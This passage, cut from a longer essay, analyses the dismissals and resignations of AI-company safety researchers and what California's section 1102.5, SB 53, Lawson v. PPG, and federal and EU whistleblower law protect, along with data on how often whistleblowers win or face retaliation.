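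Nearly all experts rejected Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, which made it easy for people to accept his dismissal. But whether he was right about LaMDA has no bearing on whether he broke the rules. If LaMDA had been sentient, he would still have broken the same rules, though many more people would now think he was right to break them.

### What makes an allegation credible

Supporters of fired researchers tend to read too much into a company's vague public statements. Meta said as little about its 20 leakers as OpenAI did about Korbak, and no one has suggested that Meta was covering up a safety problem. It is harder to excuse a company for being vague with the employee. If Korbak broke a rule in his messages to METR, OpenAI could have told him which one without invading anyone's privacy. Lawyers may have advised against it in case he sued. But if his account is accurate, OpenAI could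 not or would not tell him what its "thorough investigation" had found, which makes the allegation less believable.

The penalty should also reflect the harm. Google accused Mitchell of moving thousands of files, some containing colleagues' private data, and many companies could fire an employee for that. Including one line of forecast in a document for safety researchers would usually earn a warning, and Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him so. When a company punishes a breach much more severely than it seems to deserve, something else probably influenced the decision. That could be the employee's safety concern, but it could also be an earlier offence or a long-standing dislike.

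How the employer discovered the breach matters more than how soon the firing followed the complaint. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), Korbak, Balesni and Wang regularly posted about AI safety, so almost any firing date would have followed one of their warnings. Aschenbrenner's document, however, had apparently done no noticeable harm in more than six months when OpenAI found it by searching his files, which an employer looking for an excuse to fire him would also do. The automatic alarm that Google described in Mitchell's case gives less reason for that suspicion.

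A prior warning makes an allegation more credible if it concerned the same conduct. Meta's staff had received a warning memo, and Lemoine had weeks of paid leave in which to reconsider. Aschenbrenner had also been warned, but he says it was for writing to the board, not for sharing documents outside the company. Neither Korbak nor Balesni mentions having received a warning. An employer may reasonably fire someone without warning for a grave breach, such as selling model weights. It is harder to see why OpenAI would do so when an employee had misjudged how much to tell an approved investigator.

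Outsiders would learn more from knowing whether a company punishes similar leaks equally than from any of these, though they can almost never find out. OpenAI fires people who use its secrets to make money. But there is no publicly known case of it firing someone with no history of complaints for showing a document to a safety researcher, unless Izmailov's is one.

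## What whistleblower law protects in these cases

An employee who breaks a confidentiality rule may still be legally protected, depending on what they disclosed and to whom. Most of the firings took place in California, where Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in every industry. SB 53, a California AI safety law, added protections for some employees of AI developers from 1 January 2026, as CalMatters (2025) reported. Both laws protect reports to the authorities and to people inside the company who can act on them, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

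No court has applied either statute to any of these firings, so any conclusion about a particular firing is only a reading of the text, and a judge might read it differently.

### Section 1102.5 and reports of lawbreaking

Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. According to the text in Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), the information must go to one of these recipients:

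- a government or law enforcement agency
- a person with authority over the employee
- another employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation
- a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry

The section protects employees even if they were wrong about the law, as long as their belief was reasonable. It also applies when reporting problems was part of the job, which helps safety staff, since companies pay them to find faults. Employees are also protected if the employer believes they have made a report or may make one. An employer who fires the wrong person over a complaint can therefore be liable, according to the law firm Work Lawyers' guide, *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*.

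Many AI safety warnings don't qualify for protection because they don't report a breach of law. A researcher who tells a manager that a model might escape its developer's control is describing a danger, but usually not a violation of any statute. Devin Kim says his supervisor at xAI tried to avoid testing that the European Union required, but section 1102.5 mentions only local, state and federal law. His lawyers would have to show that he also reasonably suspected a breach of American law.

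Ryan Beiermeister might have a stronger claim if she told a manager that ChatGPT was producing sexual material involving children, because such material is illegal. The public knows only that she reportedly thought the guardrails were too weak. The law could also cover Timnit Gebru's complaints to Google managers about discrimination, which is illegal too, but probably not her criticism of language models. It is harder to argue that the law covers her message to the mailing list, because few of the people on it could have corrected a violation.

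The section also does not apply to action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information". At a company that treats nearly everything as proprietary, a broad reading of those words would leave employees little protection. But a trade secret has to be valuable because competitors don't know it, so the category is narrower than confidential information and does not obviously include the fact that a team skipped a safety test.

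### Lawson v. PPG and the burden of proof

Under Section 1102.6, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

For years some courts ignored this section and used an older test from discrimination law, which required the employee to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. The California Supreme Court ended the confusion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), in an opinion by Justice Kruger.

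Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in Lowe's home improvement stores. PPG's managers gave him the highest rating the first time they joined him on his rounds, but his scores soon fell and he often missed his sales targets. In spring 2017 PPG put him on a performance improvement plan. He says his supervisor told him that same spring to tint slow-selling paint to colours nobody had ordered, so that Lowe's would have to sell it cheaply and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson refused and made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him. Some months later the supervisor recommended firing him, and PPG did.

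A federal judge threw out the claim because Lawson could not show that poor performance was a pretext. Kruger held that he did not have to, because an employee meets the initial burden by showing that a retaliatory reason contributed, even if the employer also had a genuine one. She did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

This matters a great deal when a firing had more than one motive. If a jury thinks it 60 per cent likely that a complaint helped cause the firing, and 60 per cent likely that the company would have fired the employee regardless, the employee wins. She has met her standard of proof, but the company has not met its higher standard of clear and convincing evidence. The law sets no percentages, but 60 would fall short of that higher standard. In the disputes over leaks, if the law protects the employee's earlier report, she would not need to prove that the leak was invented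 or trivial.

An amendment that took effect in January 2024, the latest change listed in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), made the first step easier still. If the employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to rebut that presumption. An employee who wins can get the job back, lost pay, damages and legal fees. But the employee gets nothing if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, Work Lawyers explains.

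### SB 53 and dangers that break no law

SB 53 protects warnings about some dangers that break no law, but only for certain employees and only at companies above a very high computing threshold. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have done so, though the list will grow as companies train larger models.

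A "covered employee" is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes injury or loss of property, and a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and that a broad reading might include anyone responsible for information security. A narrow reading might include only people who work on catastrophic risks. The law does not protect contractors, though companies often hire them to test models.

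The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

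- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that might talk 30 teenagers into suicide does not come close to meeting this definition. LawAI adds that a model that put hundreds of lives at risk might not meet it either if the deaths would occur at different times and in different ways.

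SB 53 covers danger from a risk, which an employee can report before any harm occurs. San Francisco Public Press's table comparing whistleblower laws is therefore too harsh when it lists people who speak up that early as unprotected. But the employee has to estimate the size of a disaster in advance, which Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the paper would take "a crystal ball".

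The report must go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. If it doesn't, an OpenAI researcher could safely write to the Attorney General but perhaps not to Greg Casar, the congressman who took up the October firings.

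Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any accused in a report. The employee may not stay anonymous, because few people know about any particular safety problem and the law doesn't forbid the company from working out who wrote the report. Using the channel requires only good faith, but claiming protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

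The burden of proof is the same as in section 1102.6. A court can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would make other covered employees afraid to speak up. The order cannot stop the company from firing the employee for an unrelated reason.

The rules that applied to each dismissal depend on its date.

| Dismissal | Section 1102.5 | SB 53's protections |
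|---|---|---|
| Gebru, December 2020; Mitchell, February 2021 | In force, but courts disagreed about the burden of proof | Not in force |
| Lemoine, July 2022 | In force, after *Lawson* settled the burden of proof | Not in force |
| Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, April 2024; Kim and Gruendel, September 2025 | In force, with the 90-day presumption | Not in force |
| Beiermeister, early January 2026 | In force, with the 90-day presumption | Newly in force |
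| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, about 1 October 2026 | In force, with the 90-day presumption | In force |

### A security memo to the board

Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's directors a memo warning that foreign actors could steal the company's secrets. The directors probably qualify as recipients under section 1102.5 because they can dismiss the chief executive, and so arguably have authority over everyone who works for the company. OpenAI could reply that a director has power only as part of the board. But Aschenbrenner had also shown the memo to a couple of OpenAI's leaders, who would qualify if they were his superiors.

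The memo's content is a bigger problem. No general law at the time set a standard for how well an AI company had to guard its model weights. California requires businesses to protect customers' personal information, but he describes the memo as being about weights and algorithmic secrets. Section 1102.5 probably did not protect the memo unless it also pointed to something illegal, such as a false statement to investors about security.

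If the section did protect the memo, he would have a good case. He says OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason it fired him rather than just warning him. If a court believed him, that would be direct evidence that the memo was a contributing factor. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway, despite apparently having told him otherwise. According to Work Lawyers, the deadline to sue is three years, so he has until April 2027.

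An employee who sent the same memo today would have more protection, though SB 53 does not treat a foreign state's theft of weights as a catastrophe in itself. The employee would have to argue that the stolen model could then, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. A collapse in the value of OpenAI's shares would not count towards the billion-dollar threshold, because the law excludes losses of equity.

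The transparency rules offer an easier route to protection. A large developer must publish how it protects unreleased weights and then follow what it published. A memo saying that OpenAI was ignoring its published security measures would report a violation of state law. Any employee could make that report under section 1102.5, whether or not SB 53 covered their job. Protection for a memo about poor security could depend on whether its author had compared the company's security with its published promises.

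### Material shared with an evaluator

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are not protected recipients under either statute. They are private organisations rather than government agencies or public bodies, and they are not part of OpenAI and do not supervise its staff. Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote about the October firings in a post that Nolan quotes. He said he knew of no law protecting a disclosure to an outside safety organisation and that it "probably shouldn't be" protected.

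The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government evaluator within the US Department of Commerce, would presumably count as a federal authority. If a test result revealed a catastrophic risk, SB 53 could therefore protect an employee who emailed it to the centre, but not one who emailed it to a private evaluator such as METR. The law requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not protect staff who talk to those third parties. LawAI notes that third-party evaluators are also unprotected, even if they help a government investigation.

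Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni could still have a claim based on what they said inside OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni discussed his work on monitorability with directors and senior executives. If he told them that a planned design could let a model evade the company's control and cause a disaster on the scale SB 53 describes, the law might protect that report. To defeat his claim, OpenAI would then have to prove that he had shared confidential material and that it would have fired him for that alone. Nobody has published a message in which he gave such a warning.

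Section 1102.5 also covers employees whose employer expects them to report something. California's Attorney General issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the week of the firings, according to Nolan. If OpenAI had dismissed Korbak because it feared what he might tell the state about the attack on Hugging Face, he would not need to have told the state anything to be covered. This is hypothetical, since neither he nor the others have accused OpenAI of it. Jasmine Wang's click on an executive's email was not a disclosure to anyone, so she would need to show that a protected report she had made contributed to her firing.

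### Federal and European law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who suspects a violation can therefore show documents to a lawyer before deciding what to do. The immunity protects against lawsuits and prosecution over the secret but not against dismissal, and it does not cover disclosures to evaluators or journalists.

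The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding reports to the agency about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule by requiring staff to give up the awards the agency pays for useful tips and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The leaked exit contract supports the complaint about awards, but it left signers free to give agencies information. Other OpenAI agreements may have had different terms. The SEC has penalized private companies over award waivers before, including Monolith Resources, which paid $225,000 in 2023. But the rule would help a safety researcher only if the concern also involved securities law, for instance if a company had lied to investors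 about its testing.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, which is almost exactly what Aschenbrenner's memo described. The bill would stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into arbitration.

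In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the campaigners Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered the amendment the protections' best chance of a vote. The amendment was still a proposal in late August.

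Congress could also weaken existing protections. A draft bill that senators were negotiating in September would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That could remove SB 53's protections, but probably not those in section 1102.5, which is a general employment law.

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and protects some public disclosures, such as those about an imminent danger to the public. An employer that dismisses someone after a protected report has to show that it had other grounds. An OpenAI employee in Dublin might be able to rely on the directive, but one in San Francisco probably could not.

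### What the companies promise

Company policies can offer more protection than the statutes do. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* protects anyone who raises a concern in good faith, whereas the California statutes require reasonable cause. The policy also preserves the right to make protected disclosures, but this does not help someone who talks to an evaluator, because the law does not protect that disclosure.

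Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets its rules for developing dangerous models. In the October 2024 version, the company promised that staff could report breaches anonymously and that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Confidentiality rules would still apply.

At-will disclaimers can make such promises hard to enforce, but SB 53 at least requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their legal rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing every year. Luskin (2025) welcomed this requirement in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but otherwise criticised the law.

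### Objections to wider protection

Companies worry most about trade secrets. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. Early drafts protected contractors, board members and all employees. In the first week of September 2025, legislators removed the protections for most of these people. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people had these protections, far more might use them unfairly against the companies.

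This is a good reason not to protect every disclosure to the press, but a poor reason to exclude contractors who write to the Attorney General. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. Officials could handle contractors' reports the same way. The newspaper found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, railways and motor vehicles protect contractors and cover any safety hazard, and those industries also have valuable secrets.

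Disclosures to evaluators are a harder case. An evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement is much less likely than a journalist to publish a secret, but it doesn't have a public official's legal duties. Legislators could limit protection to disclosures made to evaluators the developer had already approved, on the subject they were investigating. Such a rule might have protected Korbak, depending on what he told METR. A company could still fire someone who sent the same records to a friend at another laboratory.

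Employers also fear that people who expect to lose their jobs will make a complaint to protect themselves. PPG told the court that the easier standard would let too many "meritless claims" go to trial. The concern is reasonable, since Lawson had been missing his sales targets. Kruger replied that a judge can still end a case before trial if the employer proves it would have made the same decision anyway. She added that PPG should take any objections to the standard to the Legislature, which chose it.

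A company that fires a poor engineer based on her managers' unwritten impressions may lose her lawsuit even if the managers were right, so it might keep her or pay her to leave quietly. The 90-day presumption adds to this risk because employees can choose when to complain. But employers can reduce the risk by recording poor performance as it happens, whereas an employee cannot get the managers' messages before she sues.

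## How often dismissed whistleblowers win or are proved right

American employees who file government complaints alleging retaliation for whistleblowing almost never win a ruling, though about a fifth get something, usually through a settlement. Nobody knows how often dismissed whistleblowers were right about what they reported. The most useful research is about corporate fraud, and none of it covers AI companies.

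### Employees who exposed corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed those likely to be groundless, such as those a judge dismissed or the company settled for under $3 million. For each fraud, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first revealed it. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds that the company's own management or board did not reveal.

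They then looked at what happened to the employees in 27 cases. In ten, the employee stayed anonymous. The other 17 gave their names, and 14 of them (82 per cent) lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with much reduced responsibilities.

Two of those 14 people do not look like victims of retaliation. Weston Smith, a vice president of HealthSouth, received a 27-month sentence himself. Carl Vogel, the chief executive of ICG, left soon after forcing the firm to reveal its accounting problems and was running another company within a year. On the other hand, William Kerley of JDN Realty is counted among the three who suffered no such harm, although he sued for wrongful dismissal and got $2.3 million.

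Dyck and colleagues say in their introduction that the employees "allege" they suffered because they exposed the fraud, but later drop the word. Five of the 17 cases involved a wrongful dismissal suit. In those cases, the researchers could not tell whether the company had fired the employee for complaining internally or the employee had exposed the fraud in revenge for being fired. *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (Moberly, 2012) nevertheless cites the study as showing that 82 per cent of employee whistleblowers suffered retaliation, which is more than the study can support.

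The sample also consists almost entirely of people who were right, because the researchers had removed the weak cases. Even the remaining cases were only alleged frauds, since the companies settled, usually without admitting anything. The 82 per cent therefore doesn't show how many dismissed whistleblowers were right. Suppose 20 employees report real frauds and 200 report frauds that never happened, and companies push out 16 of the first group and 100 of the second. Then 80 per cent of the employees who were right lost their jobs, but they make up only 16 of the 116 people pushed out.

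The sample used by Dyck and colleagues also leaves out some people who were right. Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chief executive about its accounting in 2001. Her supervisor tried to fire her, and human resources asked outside lawyers whether the company could. According to Moberly, the lawyers replied that neither Texas nor federal law protected her. She moved to another job at Enron. Watkins is not in the sample because Dyck and colleagues credit The Wall Street Journal with exposing the fraud. Unlike the AI cases, hers includes a published message in which the company discussed firing her.

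### Retaliation complaints to the Labor Department

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars publicly traded companies from punishing employees for reporting fraud. One campaigner for whistleblowers called the act "the promised land". An employee complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, and can then ask an administrative law judge for a fresh hearing. The burden of proof favours employees, much as it does in California's section 1102.6.

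Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined every whistleblower decision, published or not, from roughly the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. OSHA decided 361 complaints and found for 13 employees, or 3.6 per cent. Judges found for six out of 93, or 6.5 per cent. By comparison, employees won 13 per cent of employment cases in federal court between 1979 and 2000, while plaintiffs in other kinds of case won 53 per cent.

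Most of the employees lost on legal points, before anyone decided why their employers had punished them. Moberly found that OSHA rejected two-thirds of cases on such points, and judges rejected 95 per cent. A third of those who lost before a judge had missed the deadline for filing a complaint, which was then 90 days. Others worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, or had reported fraud that the judge did not consider securities fraud.

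When judges considered whether whistleblowing had caused the punishment, employees won 55.6 per cent of the time, though this can be only about ten cases, since judges found for six employees in all. OSHA found for employees in 10.7 per cent of the cases where it reached this question, and Moberly argues that OSHA was misapplying the burden of proof.

An employee could therefore be right about the fraud, be fired for reporting it, and still lose her claim because she filed it on the 91st day. Winning does not prove that she was right either, because the act also protects employees whose reasonable beliefs turn out to be mistaken.

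Employees' chances then got worse. During fiscal years 2006 to 2008, OSHA found for employers 488 times in a row, and by the end of 2011 employees had won 1.8 per cent of 1,260 decisions. Corporate defence lawyers blamed weak complaints, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010). But the Labor Department's inspector general found that about 80 per cent of whistleblower investigations in the year to October 2009 omitted at least one of eight essential elements, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*. Both explanations may be partly true, since an investigator who skips steps will probably dismiss some good complaints along with the bad ones.

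OSHA's latest published figures appear to run to fiscal year 2023. From fiscal year 2018 to 2023, employees won nine Sarbanes-Oxley rulings and lost 466, a success rate of 1.9 per cent. The table also shows complaints under the laws that protect nuclear and aviation workers. Those workers often warn about danger, so their complaints resemble those of AI safety staff more closely than Sarbanes-Oxley complaints do.

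| Outcome, fiscal years 2018–2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley (fraud) | Energy Reorganization Act (nuclear) | AIR21 (aviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling for the employee | 9 (1%) | 2 (1%) | 13 (3%) |
| Settlement | 156 (19%) | 43 (27%) | 81 (17%) |
| Dismissal | 466 (58%) | 91 (57%) | 330 (68%) |
| Employee withdrew | 83 (10%) | 17 (11%) | 60 (12%) |
| Case moved to federal court | 89 (11%) | 6 (4%) | 0 |
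| Total | 803 | 159 | 484 |

Nuclear and aviation workers almost never won a ruling either. Settlements account for most of the favourable outcomes under all three laws. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar pattern for fiscal year 2007. Whistleblowers got a favourable outcome in about 21 per cent of the complaints OSHA closed that year, nearly always by settling.

Settlements are hard to count as wins or losses, because companies also pay to be rid of weak claims. Moberly asked the Labor Department for the amounts but had not received them when he published, so the table would not distinguish a settlement of two weeks' pay from one of a million dollars. The employees who moved to federal court may have had some of the strongest cases, but OSHA's figures don't show how those cases ended. People who settled before complaining, or never complained, don't appear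 in any of these figures.

These figures bear on Attaullah Baig's dispute with Meta. Meta points out that the Labor Department dismissed his earlier complaint after finding no retaliation. This is stronger evidence for Meta than a dismissal for a missed deadline would be, because the department decided whether Meta had retaliated. But the department dismisses most of the complaints it decides, and auditors have found many of its investigations inadequate, so the decision supports Meta less than it might seem to.

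### Surveys of people who reported misconduct

Surveys include the many employees who never sue. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, surveyed 2,845 employees of US companies in 2023. According to its report *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), 46 per cent had observed misconduct, and 64 per cent of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 49 per cent said they had experienced retaliation.

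Firing was not among the five most common forms of retaliation. About a quarter of the people in this part of the survey said that colleagues or supervisors had ignored them, and similar numbers reported bad assignments or verbal abuse. A further 21 per cent said their supervisor had excluded them from decisions or work.

The retaliation rate varies too much between surveys to serve as a reliable base rate. Moberly quotes 12 per cent in 2007 and 22 per cent in 2011, from the same American series. PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey* put it at 44 per cent in 2018. For 2020, ECI's chief executive told Corporate Compliance Insights that it was nearly eight in ten, but ECI's later report, which covers only for-profit companies, gives 66 per cent for that year. Retaliation is very unlikely to have become six times as common in 13 years, so changes in the questions or the sample probably explain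 a good part of the rise.

British workers report less retaliation. In a 2024 survey by the Institute of Business Ethics, 29 per cent of those who had raised a concern described retaliation or some personal disadvantage, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Employees ‘fear retaliation’ as workplace bullying and sexual harassment goes unreported*. The lowest figure comes from a 1991 study, cited by Moberly, in which 6 per cent of internal auditors, whom companies pay to find financial wrongdoing, had suffered reprisals.

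All these surveys record what employees believed about their managers' motives. Someone given a dull assignment after reporting a colleague may blame the report when the manager had simply run out of interesting work. But employees can also miss retaliation, for instance if a manager blocks a promotion they did not know they were being considered for.

### What AI company staff say

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results from a representative survey of staff at the leading AI companies. AIWI, the non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, has been running one with Coventry University and has promised to publish a report. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers barriers to speaking up and the channels available for it.

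The survey will have its own selection problem, because people choose whether to take part. Those with a grievance may be more likely to answer, and the most frightened may stay away. AIWI does not track IP addresses or require respondents to name their employer. But to keep out impostors, it asks questions that only an insider could answer and looks for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form, which might make nervous employees wonder how anonymous the survey is.

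*Call on AI Companies* reports that many of the current and former staff AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected using them to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which fits ECI's finding that exclusion is more common than dismissal. The interviews do not show how common these views are among insiders.

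Companies can make such research harder. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI campaigned among the company's employees about internal whistleblowing channels, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. Answers from the companies are easier to get. For its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked them who can receive a report and whether former staff and contractors have fewer protections, but their answers don't show whether their engineers have read the policies.

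University of Manchester researchers interviewed AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. According to the university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), many recognised ethical risks in their systems but lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. These engineers did not necessarily work at companies building the most advanced models, and their feeling powerless does not show that they feared dismissal.

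Once AIWI publishes its results, they can be roughly compared with those of the British survey. In that survey, 40 per cent of employees cited fear for their job as a deterrent to speaking up, and 42 per cent doubted their employer would act on the problem. If AI staff gave similar answers, their industry would look fairly typical in these respects.

### Applying these figures to AI companies

Disputes at AI companies will probably follow the same pattern, with few rulings and more settlements. The companies have the usual reasons to settle, and arbitration may keep other disputes from becoming public.

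The 2 per cent success rate is a poor guide to AI cases because Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers publicly traded companies, and OpenAI and xAI were private when they dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Devin Kim. Kim is suing in a California court, where he can put his case to a jury instead of an OSHA investigator. The 13 per cent rate in federal employment cases may be a slightly better guide, but it comes from before 2001 and largely from discrimination claims.

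The fraud study is even harder to apply. A fraud has usually already happened and accountants can examine it, whereas many AI safety concerns are about something that may never happen, or that might happen only with a model no one has built yet. Ryan Beiermeister's reported worry about teenagers was tested within months, because OpenAI could measure how often its age checks failed. A warning about losing control of a far more capable system may go untested for years, and the company might prevent the disaster by acting on the warning. Any list of AI employees who have been proved right will therefore overrepresent those who warned about immediate, measurable harms.

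The low rate of reprisals against internal auditors is mildly encouraging for safety researchers, whose job is also to find faults. Companies may tolerate criticism more readily from people they hired to criticise. But auditors belong to an established profession with agreed standards, whereas safety researchers often have to persuade a manager that the problem exists.

Dismissals are also a poor measure of how AI companies treat critics in general. If these companies resemble other employers, they retaliate mostly without firing people, by ignoring them, giving them worse work or leaving them out of decisions.

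## What a dismissal shows about a company that a resignation does not

Employees often quit when their company ignores them or leaves them out of decisions, and outsiders tend to count these resignations together with the firings. In May 2024, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* listed seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI within six months and called the departures "part of a larger pattern". OpenAI had fired two of them, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, while the other five, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had apparently left by choice.

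When a company fires someone, its managers choose the penalty and usually give a reason. If they fired the person for dissent, the firing is direct evidence of how the company treats dissent. A resignation is the employee's choice, so it mainly shows what that person believed and was willing to give up. Outsiders learn about the company only from the employee's account and the company's reaction.

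### Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, expecting the company to invest much more in safety as its systems became more capable. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Altman claimed to agree, but that not much changed. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to build AGI responsibly.

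Kokotajlo then refused to sign the exit agreement, expecting to lose his vested equity as a result. In a forum discussion started by the LessWrong user simeon_c, he estimated that the equity made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he wrote that he didn't yet know what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it.

OpenAI later restored Kokotajlo's equity, according to Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who represented him without charge and whose article Mowshowitz summarised. But Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused, so it doesn't make his refusal less sincere.

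Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing, which is strong evidence that he believed what he said about OpenAI but much weaker evidence that he was right. Because his refusal helped bring the company's written exit agreements to light, outsiders learned more about OpenAI from his resignation than from most of the disputed firings.

### Jacob Coxon, September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

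Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under but did not call it fake. Coxon said that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and employees had to stay for six before any equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". This is hard to reconcile with his statement that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, unless he considered the race itself irresponsible.

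Anthropic's staff hardly disputed what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan to keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) concluded that the disagreement "was never about the facts".

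That seems largely right, and it limits what outsiders can learn about Anthropic from the resignation. Hubinger and Coxon had similar fears, but Hubinger stayed. Coxon's exit shows that he no longer accepted the usual argument for staying, that less careful people would otherwise build the technology. Hubinger's reply is better evidence of how prepared Anthropic was, because working on the problem was his job.

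### Cost, knowledge and freedom to speak

Coxon could have waited two months and left with some equity. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, admired him for leaving when he did. She argued that the timing protected him from accusations of making millions from Anthropic's forthcoming share sale while preaching restraint to others. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but it would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning.

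Losing a salary by being fired is not evidence of conviction, because an employee fired for carelessness loses it too. A fired employee can show conviction only by giving up something else, as Aschenbrenner did when he turned down nearly $1 million rather than sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

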